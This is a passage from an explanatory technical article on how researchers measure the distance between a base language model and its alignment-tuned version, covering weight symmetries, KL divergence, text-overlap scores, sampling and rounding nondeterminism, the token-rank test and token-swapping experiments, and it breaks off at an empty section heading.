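# Measuring how far alignment fine-tuning moves a language model

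## What does it mean for fine-tuning to move a model?

Pretraining produces a language model that continues text. In alignment fine-tuning, developers train it further, on much less data, until it answers questions, keeps to the form of a conversation and refuses some requests. The model is called the base model before this training and the tuned model after it. Researchers want to know how far apart the two are because the distance bears on what the tuned model may have lost and what else changed. They have measured this distance in the text the models write, the probabilities used to generate it, the internal states that produce those probabilities, and the weights (the billions of stored numbers that training adjusts), but the results often disagree.

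*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two continuations of the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name, followed by rambling text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. The continuation from Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning the Llama model, also gives Bush's name, then adds the dates of his two terms and stops. The full answers suggest that fine-tuning changed the model substantially, but comparing only the fact or the first three words, which are the same in both, would not show this.

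### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and a stack of blocks, or layers, then rewrites these vectors in turn. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts in each block, attention, which mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same family as the one above, each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so the nine words about the president produce more than a million numbers.

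Attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model predicts the next token from the state at the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). An unembedding matrix converts this state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the prompt, and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end.

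Fine-tuning directly changes only a model's weights. For a given prompt, the weights determine the activations, the activations determine the next-token probabilities, and the text is sampled from those probabilities. Comparing texts requires only the models' answers, but it misses changes that don't affect the text and picks up random variation from sampling. Comparing next-token probabilities removes that randomness and detects shifts too small to change a word. Comparing activations can reveal changes that later layers cancel before they reach the output. Comparing weights captures everything that training altered without needing a prompt, but because no prompt is run, it doesn't directly show what those changes do.

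### The training between base model and assistant

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. It is trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but developers normally compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. The examples follow a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each user and assistant turn begins and ends.

Preference tuning starts from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes a longer route: developers train a separate reward model on the pairs, let the language model write its own answers, and adjust it towards the ones that score well. In tasks such as mathematics, an automatic check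 of the answer can supply the reward instead. The usual objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(tuned || reference)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. This kind of training therefore has a distance built into it. The reference, though, is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, which has usually been through SFT already. A small penalty at the end of a run is weak evidence about the distance from the pretrained model.

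A measured distance between two checkpoints means little unless we know which two were compared, because fine-tuning now produces many checkpoints. Lambert traces how the sequence of stages has grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) went through SFT on about 10,000 examples, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through SFT, a long stretch of reinforcement learning, SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning. In several recipes from 2026, developers start with a shared SFT stage, train separate specialists from it (more than ten for DeepSeek V4), and distil these into a single model.

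### Why no single distance exists

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but very different weights can compute exactly the same function, as Wolanowsky and colleagues prove for complete language models. Swapping two hidden neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the output unchanged. Attention allows more freedom. Its query matrix W_q and key matrix W_k enter the computation only through the product W_q W_kᵀ, so multiplying W_q by any invertible matrix G and W_k by the inverse transpose of G leaves the product unchanged. If G is 1,000 times the identity matrix, the query weights grow by a factor of 1,000 and the key weights shrink by the same factor, but every probability stays the same, apart from rounding. The weight distance between two models can therefore be arbitrarily large even when their behaviour is identical.

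Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a copy. It starts from the base weights and takes small steps, typically with learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining, so subtracting one set of weights from the other makes more sense than it would for two networks trained separately. Still, the example shows that the size of a weight change can't be taken as the size of a change in behaviour.

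The reverse case, a small change in the weights and a visible change in the answer, is easy to produce. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 altered copies of 19 open models, mostly by rounding weights, deleting some of them or adding random noise, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. Even a large alteration leaves that token the same if its margin over the second most likely token is wide, but almost any alteration is enough to change it when the margin is close to zero. At the numerical precision of these models, a median of 1.2% of steps had an exact tie for first place. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer continues from a different word.

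Benchmark scores can hide changes in a model's individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examines how quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory, affects answers to multiple-choice questions. The model chooses its wrong answers by thinner margins than its right ones, so the wrong answers change more often. Enough of them change to the correct option to roughly offset the right answers that become wrong.

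Even two measures computed from the same probabilities can grow at different rates. Felicio argues that if a disturbance shifts the logits by a small amount ε, the margin moves in proportion to ε while the KL divergence grows with ε². Reducing the disturbance to a tenth of its size cuts the KL divergence to about a hundredth, but the number of changed tokens only to about a tenth.

Two models can assign similar probabilities and still have dissimilar activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map turns the final representations of one into those of the other. In their construction, both models put nearly all the probability on the same token, so differences in how they arrange the other tokens barely affect KL.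 The proof shows only that such pairs can be constructed, though the team found a similar mismatch in image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. A base model and its tuned copy start from identical activations and may well stay closer than the theorem guarantees. It is safer to infer different activations from clearly different outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that activations must then differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference.

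Any measure that uses more than the weights depends on the choice of prompts. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may look alike just because the test inputs are easy. The prompt format also affects the result. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared three base models with their tuned versions on harmful requests and counted how many directions it takes to cover 95% of the shift in activations. A naive comparison gives the tuned model its chat template and the base model plain text. When both models got the template, the count fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, depending on the model family, so much of the apparent complexity of alignment had come from formatting tokens.

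### Why the size of the change matters

Much of the interest in these distances goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has already learned to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model, in 43% of cases.

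On this view, the tuned model should differ from its base model in a narrow way. In one version of this prediction, described by Laubrock, the internal representations stay largely intact and only the way the model reads them out into an answer changes. It is less clear which measure should be small. Supporters of the hypothesis have called adaptation superficial because it takes little data, changes few parameters, or can be achieved by a good prompt without changing the weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the hypothesis never defines knowledge, capabilities or formats. They instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the pretrained model. This puts the three arguments on one scale, but it measures the information an adaptation needs,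 and a very short program can still move a model a long way. Lambert considers the hypothesis wrong for models trained with heavy reinforcement learning.

Developers have a more practical reason to care, because fine-tuning can cause forgetting, a drop in performance on tasks the model could do before. A change of style alone would probably do less damage than a change throughout the network. The KL penalty exists for a similar reason, to stop optimisation from moving a capable starting model too far. Other side effects are harder to anticipate because they involve skills that assistant training doesn't obviously target. Laubrock found that, across six open-weight model families, post-training on average made the models' answers worse at telling AI-written German texts from human ones, but fixed several base models' poor answers about whether negated statements are true.

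### Four questions for every measure

A measured distance between two models is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which changes the measure ignores by construction, which inputs the researchers used, what a null comparison gives, and whether the distance predicts anything about behaviour.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. By design, rotating all of a model's activations, rescaling them together or adding the same vector to each does not change the score. This is usually sensible, because the order and orientation of neurons carry no meaning of their own, but it could hide the largest part of the change from alignment fine-tuning. In Nakamura's three model families, a single average shift shared by harmful and harmless requests accounted for most of the concentration in the activation difference.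 If fine-tuning only added such a constant vector, CKA would stay at 1.

The result depends on which model's answers are used for the comparison, as well as on the prompts and their format. Averaging over the base model's answers gives the forward KL divergence, and averaging over the tuned model's answers gives the reverse KL divergence. The same pair of models can score low on one and high on the other.

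A null comparison applies the same measure where no relevant change exists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows why similarity scores need one. Even for unrelated activations, the expected CKA is above zero, and it rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so the effect is considerable with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred prompts. The paper proposes shuffling the pairing between the two sets of activations many times to find the scores that would arise by chance. This null tests whether two networks have anything in common, which is already clear for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Studies of alignment need a null closer to their own question, such as the same training with the alignment content removed.

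*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes a control of this kind. One DPO run used real preferences. Another used the same prompts and responses but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of the pairs, which left no net preference to learn. On a stable-rank score, which is low when a few directions hold most of the weight change, the real run scored 0.053 and the control 0.055, against 0.436 for random noise. Nearly all of the concentration therefore appears without preference learning, at least at the modest strength of preference learning in these runs. A comparison with noise alone would have made the concentration look like an effect of preference learning. The two runs shared the unswapped half of their pairs, so they were not fully independent.

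Prediction is the hardest of the four tests, because a large change may not be important. Nakamura removed single directions of the activation shift from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts. Removing the largest direction lowered the refusal rate from 97% to 84%, but the rate was 99% with only the second largest removed. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with output probabilities. Perplexity, which is high when a model gives held-out text a low probability, did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they chose their checkpoints by hand.

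## What can overlap between two models' texts show?

It is easy to give a base model and its tuned version the same prompts and read their answers, but harder to score how similar the answers are. Most similarity scores come from machine translation and summarisation, where researchers wanted to measure how close a computer's text was to a person's, and they work imperfectly for comparing two models.

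### Shared words and word pairs

The simplest scores count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that two texts share. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of overlap scores for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference text gives recall (R), and dividing it by the number in the candidate text gives precision (P). Studies often combine the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

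BLEU, the most widely used score in machine translation, starts from precision. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

BLEU = BP · exp( Σ wₙ log pₙ )

where pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference and wₙ is a weight. With n running from 1 to 4 and equal weights, the second factor is the geometric mean of four precisions. The brevity penalty BP lowers the score of a candidate shorter than the reference. It equals exp(1 − r/c) for a reference of r words and a candidate of c words, and 1 if the candidate is longer.

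Suppose the base model answers "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and the tuned model answers "the capital of Australia is Sydney". Each answer has five pairs of adjacent words and they share four, so ROUGE-2 precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. If the tuned model answers "Canberra is the capital" instead, only one of its three pairs, "the capital", matches. Precision is then 1/3, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.25, so the true answer gets less than a third of the false answer's F1.

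| Tuned model's answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Canberra is the capital | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

ROUGE-1 hardly separates the two answers because it ignores word order. BLEU is zero for the true answer because that answer shares no run of three words with the base model's answer, and one zero precision makes the geometric mean zero. Software often adds smoothing to avoid this.

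### Similar meanings in different words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with a comparison of vectors. A language model called BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The score then pairs each token in one text with the token in the other whose vector points in the most similar direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. For a reference with |x| tokens,

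R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x̂ⱼ)

where xᵢ is a reference token's vector and x̂ⱼ a candidate token's. Precision is the same average taken over the candidate's tokens. The paper's example is the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU is higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the sentence about imported cars means the same thing. Other studies use a simpler embedding similarity, with one vector for each whole answer and the cosine between the two.

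Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but they may not help distinguish true answers from false ones. Canberra and Sydney are both Australian cities and the two sentences are otherwise identical, so their embeddings will probably still be very close.

Raw embedding scores are also hard to interpret, because in practice they fill only part of the range from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then rescaled every score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If the baseline were 0.85, a raw score of 0.96 would become 0.73.

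### Quality and movement

An overlap score roughly measures quality when the reference text is a trusted answer. When the reference is the base model's answer, the score measures how far fine-tuning moved the text. Two models can be equally close to a trusted answer and still write very different things.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (Yu, Qiu and Fu, 2026) used text overlap to measure answer quality. It compared dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b's answers to 100 questions, before and after DPO training, with the better-rated of two existing answers in a public dataset. ROUGE-1 F1 fell from 0.304 to 0.228, ROUGE-2 from 0.123 to 0.070 and ROUGE-L from 0.280 to 0.204. The paper calls the starting checkpoint "pre-trained", but it was already a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B with a chat template, so the figures cover only a single DPO stage.

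The drop shows that DPO changed the answers, but not by how much, because the team never scored the old answers against the new ones. It also isn't clearly a loss of quality. One question asks which government department the Met Office, Britain's weather service, joined in July 2011. Before DPO, the model describes the Met Office without answering the question; after DPO, it names a department. Cosine similarity to the reference answers was 0.960 both before and after DPO. That could mean DPO changed little, or that almost any two fluent texts on the same subject score about 0.96. Without a baseline from random pairs, we can't tell which. The BLEU scores, both below 10⁻⁵⁹, are effectively zero.

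Overlap with good reference answers can track quality surprisingly well. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. Always picking the longer answer matched users' preferences in 65.1% of cases, and two dedicated reward models matched them in roughly 76 to 78%. With references from a very weak model, BLEU matched users' preferences in only 60.9% of cases, less often than picking the longer answer did.

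The team then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a reward model. But the two tuned versions picked up different habits. The one trained on BLEU opened 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", while the one trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!". Both openings were rare in the base model, and "Certainly!" appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. Comparing the texts directly would reveal this difference, which the similar benchmark scores don't show.

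### One model against itself

Even one model's answers to the same question can differ between samples, so the baseline for overlap between two models is the overlap between two samples from one model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct word stems that two answers share divided by the number that occur in either. On 434 questions about controversial topics, two answers from Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter aligned model, scored 0.36 on average, compared with 0.17 for two answers from its base model.

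The average Jaccard similarity between two models can't exceed the geometric mean of their self-overlaps, which here is about 0.25. A score of 0.20 would therefore mean that the two models write much alike, although it looks low on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual average was 0.04.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares two models by sampling several answers from each to a fixed prompt. The test gives an effect size as well as a p-value. The effect size is more useful for measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model, because with enough samples even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

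Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes the sampling, but a single early difference then makes two answers differ from that point on. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) therefore bases its measures on the first-divergence index, the position of the first token that differs.

Rounding differences alone can make identical models produce different text. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran identical models in two 16-bit number formats, and between 49% and 100% of the greedy answers differed, depending on the model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems changed across hardware set-ups when it ran in BF16, a 16-bit format,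 compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

The share of answers that differ also grows with answer length. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a test in which software checked four tokens at a time instead of computing them one at a time. The change altered 32% of answers by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. A chance of about 0.7% per token that the answer changes is enough to produce the 60%. So a finding that 60% of greedy answers differ between a base and a tuned model means little without the answer length and the rate of difference when the same model is compared with itself.

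Answers that diverge early can still be equivalent. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's programs were identical token for token in the two formats, but 97.6% gave the same result when run. On mathematics problems, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Researchers can avoid this divergence by giving both models the same text and comparing their choices at each token.

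### Does low overlap mean lost content?

A difference in length alone can lower overlap scores. On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and Llama 2 Chat's averaged 412. If a 412-word answer contained every word of a 37-word one, their ROUGE-1 F1 would still be only about 0.16.

Lake and colleagues looked at what the aligned answers left out. For every answer from Llama 2 Chat, they drew five from the base model, some with a plain prompt and some after three example conversations. They measured how much of each base answer the chat answer covered, using word overlap and GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5 of whether the chat answer contained everything in the base answer. GPT-4 also rated how helpful the base answer was. On 50 open-ended questions, base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly had similar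 content to the chat answer.

The controversial questions can all be answered yes or no, so the team also classified each answer's stance. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while Llama 2 Chat usually presented both, and did so more consistently across samples. Its answers therefore varied less from one another, but each covered a wider range of views. The paper describes this as a shift from distributional pluralism to Overton pluralism. The overlap scores alone would have shown only the drop in variety between answers.

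The team also tried to get the aligned answers out of the base model without training it. They compared five base-model answers with one chat answer and kept the highest similarity. On the controversial questions, this was 0.11 with a plain prompt, 0.24 with three human-written examples, and 0.27 when the examples were the chat model's own answers to similar questions. Adding a summary of the answer to imitate raised it to 0.31, compared with the chat model's self-overlap of 0.36. On the open-ended questions, the prompt with the summary reached 0.33, compared with a self-overlap of 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures the useful, assistant-like part of what the base model can already write but doesn't extend it, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

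That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. The comparison is between the best of five base answers and an average for the chat model. On the controversial questions, the base model's average with summaries was 0.25, which is still high given a ceiling of about 0.31. More importantly, a summary contains much of the answer's content, so the result shows that the base model can write such an answer when told what to include, not that it would make the same points without a summary. GPT-4 is also an aligned model and may judge aligned-sounding content to be more helpful. The study covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and two sets of questions in English.

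Low overlap between the base and tuned models' texts may mean that useful content was lost, but it could equally result from longer answers, new wording or the removal of rubbish. To show a loss, researchers need to find useful content that appears in repeated samples from the base model but not in repeated samples from the tuned one.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that alignment suppresses content. It compares the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B, using ten answers from each version to each of 200 questions, and groups answers whose adjacent word pairs have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 for the base version to 3.58 for the instruct version. This is a large drop, but these groups are a poor stand-in for ideas because they depend on wording. The same rule would group "the capital of Australia is Canberra" with "the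 capital of Australia is Sydney" (0.67) but not with "Canberra is the capital" (0.14).

Tasks with checkable answers make it easier to tell how much variety is lost because a model gives fewer wrong answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.11 in the Instruct version. When they measured only correct answers, 83.4% of the drop remained on a test of formatting instructions, so the correct answers themselves had become more alike. On short programming problems only 38% remained, and the rest came from the disappearance of wrong answers. Quality control, the explanation Lake and colleagues favour, therefore accounts for much of the lost variety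 on some tasks and little on others.

Word-based and embedding scores can move in opposite directions. On story-writing prompts, a reasoning version of Olmo 3 used more varied wording than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on a score of distinct n-grams), but its stories were more similar to each other as measured by embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54).

Some of this narrowness may already exist in the base model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete metaphors. With a plain prompt, it compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of the completions compared time to a river. A comparison using plain prompts would therefore count some behaviour as movement even though four words of context can produce it in the base model. The experiment covered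 only five topics, and the base model's most common image for a topic was not always the most common one after fine-tuning.

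## How often would the base model have picked the same token?

The token-rank test compares the two models' choices at each token of a single answer, so an early difference in wording can't carry over to later tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) to test the superficial alignment hypothesis directly.

### The token-rank test

The test has four steps:

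1. The aligned model answers a prompt by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The position of the aligned model's token in the base model's ranking is its base rank, η.
4. A token counts as unshifted if η = 1, marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is above 3.

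Suppose an answer begins "Thank you for asking!" and the base model ranks "Thank" fortieth, so that token is shifted. Given "Thank", though, the base model may well rank "you" first, which makes the second token unshifted.

On 1,000 prompts, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of the tokens from Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. They put the shifted share at roughly 5–7% for three pairs of models: Llama 2 and its chat version, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Mistral and its instruct version. Most shifted tokens concerned style, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or safety, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted, such as "Chihuahua" and the details of weight and length in an answer about a dog breed. Shifts became rarer as answers went on, and after about five tokens, the tokens' average rank in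 the base model was below 5.

The team concluded that alignment mainly teaches an assistant's style, as the hypothesis predicts. It found further evidence by prompting base models with three example answers in that style. On 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat versions aligned by SFT alone or by SFT and reinforcement learning.

Agreement of 77.7% means the base model would have picked a different token 22.3% of the time, whereas rounding differences changed only about 0.7% of tokens in the test described earlier. If agreement were independent from one token to the next, the base model would reproduce ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰).

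Ranks also ignore the size of the probabilities. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.35 and the aligned model gives it 0.99, the token counts as unshifted as long as it is the base model's top choice, even though sampling from the base model would produce a different token 65% of the time. A token can also count as shifted when its base-model probability is only slightly below that of the third-ranked token.

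### The same test on other kinds of training

Continual pretraining, in which developers train a finished base model on more text, is a useful null comparison because it usually aims to add knowledge rather than an assistant's style. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the token-rank test to it using questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. Full continual pretraining shifted 5.6% of tokens in one setting and 4.4% in another. These shares are close to those Lin and colleagues found for alignment, although the models and prompts differ. A shifted share of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that training taught only style.

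The training method seems to matter more. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems built from computer programs. SFT shifted 5.5% of tokens, while reinforcement learning shifted only 0.2%.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Llama 2 (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
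| Full continual pretraining, first setting (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Full continual pretraining, second setting (*ADEPT*) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| SFT on reasoning problems (Zhang, Liao and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems (Zhang, Liao and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The last two rows don't measure distance from a pretrained model, because the starting checkpoints were already post-trained. The two runs also differed in more than method, since SFT used a learning rate five times as high as reinforcement learning and ran for about 1,500 steps instead of 190. Although reinforcement learning shifted the model less, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score on general reasoning benchmarks more, from 60.2 to 63.8, compared with 61.7 for SFT.

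Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found the same contrast in models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model. They used SFT to train one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and trained another by reinforcement learning on the same problems. The SFT model's tokens ranked much further from the base model's top choice, on both mathematics and other tasks. A likely reason is that SFT teaches a model to reproduce text from another source, while reinforcement learning rewards text the model itself sampled. A token that the base model ranks low rarely gets sampled, so it rarely gets rewarded.

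Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't show the steady decline in disagreement that Lin and colleagues saw. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 1.5-billion-parameter models on the output of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The share of tokens on which the top choices differed fell to about 0.2 early in the answer, then rose again to about 0.3. Disagreement was highest at the start of sentences, with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

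The models in this comparison differ greatly in size as well as in training. Size alone probably doesn't explain the rebound, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one throughout. Answers also vary in length, so the 500th token may be near the end of one reasoning trace and near the start of another. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) therefore divides each trace into 100 equal parts before comparing positions.

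### What the shared prefix hides

At every position, the test gives the base model the aligned model's preceding tokens instead of letting it continue from its own. Suppose an aligned model answers a harmful request with a 100-token refusal that begins with "Sorry". The base model ranks "Sorry" tenth, but once that token is in the context, it ranks each of the other 99 tokens first. Agreement is 99%, so the measured shift is only 1%, even though the base model would begin its own answer with "Sure" and go on to help.

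The arithmetic follows from how a model generates text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens,

P(y | x) = Π P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so a single small factor makes the whole answer unlikely. If the aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.001, and both then complete the refusal with near certainty, they write it 98% and 0.1% of the time. Averaging agreement over positions gives the decisive token a weight of one in a hundred.

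Real refusals are messier, but the example fits Lin and colleagues' findings that refusal words were among the most frequently shifted tokens and that shifts were concentrated at the start of answers. Shifts become rarer later in an answer partly because, after a few sentences, the base model can continue in the style of the existing text and easily repeat any fact already stated.

The test is better evidence of what the base model knows than of what it would write on its own. If the base model ranks "Chihuahua" first after a polite opening that doesn't mention the breed, it can supply that fact in the right context. Without such an opening, it may repeat the question or invent further ones. The test leaves out such text because it checks the base model's predictions only along the aligned model's response.

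### How much can a few tokens change?

Researchers can measure the effect of the tokens that differ by swapping them during generation and letting the answer continue. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) with Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, and two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with tighter limits on how far it could move from the base model than the other, DAPO. The base and tuned models gave almost identical token probabilities at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

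In the forward experiment, the base model wrote the answer, except that the tuned model supplied the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. The reverse experiment swapped the models' roles. The results below are for AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The token counts exclude replacements that didn't change the text.

| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Share of tokens swapped | Tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
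|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing between 4% and 10% of the tokens was enough to produce or remove the whole gain in accuracy. Many of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a human reader. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain came from many token choices, each with a small effect.

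The token-rank test would count most of the differences behind the improvement as unshifted or marginal. At the positions where the models differed substantially, the tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. It was also the base model's first choice in about 30% of cases.

However, besides supplying the swapped tokens, the tuned model had to process the text at every position so that the software could find where the models differed. Identifying where to intervene may be a large part of what it learned.

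*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) used a simpler rule that depends only on the base model. It found that base models are unsure where alignment changes the choice. Positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 made up 11% of the total but included over 80% of the shifted positions. The method lets a large base model write until its top probability falls below a threshold, then takes one word from a much smaller aligned model.

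Across 11 benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 33.8 and the 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 42.5. Together they averaged 57.9, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter chat model's 56.7, although the small model wrote only about 10% of the tokens. The most extreme case was joining the last letters of words, where a large Gemma 2 base model solved 6.7% of the problems and a small aligned one solved 4.7%, but the pair solved 86.0%.

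These results support one half of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The small model could hardly have supplied an ability it lacked, so much of the skill must already have been in the large base model. The results also show that a low share of changed tokens is a poor measure of how far behaviour has moved, since changing a tenth of the words took the model from failing a task to mostly solving it.

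### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter definition of "superficial" in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They call a change superficial if adjusting only the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores, can reproduce it. They froze the rest of the Llama 2 base model and trained this matrix to match the chat model's next-token probabilities.

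For the 7-billion-parameter model, the new matrix removed all toxic and harmful answers in the tests, as full alignment did. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative, rose from 34% to 66%, close to the chat model's 68%. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Averaged over two model sizes, the matrix recovered 58% of the gain from full alignment in mathematics and 78% on TruthfulQA. The style prompt from Lin and colleagues raised the smaller model's mathematics accuracy only to 4.9%.

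One of the paper's examples shows what the output layer did not recover. A customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The base model with the new matrix sets out much the same steps as the chat model but gives the total as $894 instead of $694. When the original base model is given the chat model's answer, its top choice at that digit is also 8 rather than 6. A count of shifted tokens gives this digit the same weight as a change from "The" to "Therefore".

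### How long a program does the change need?

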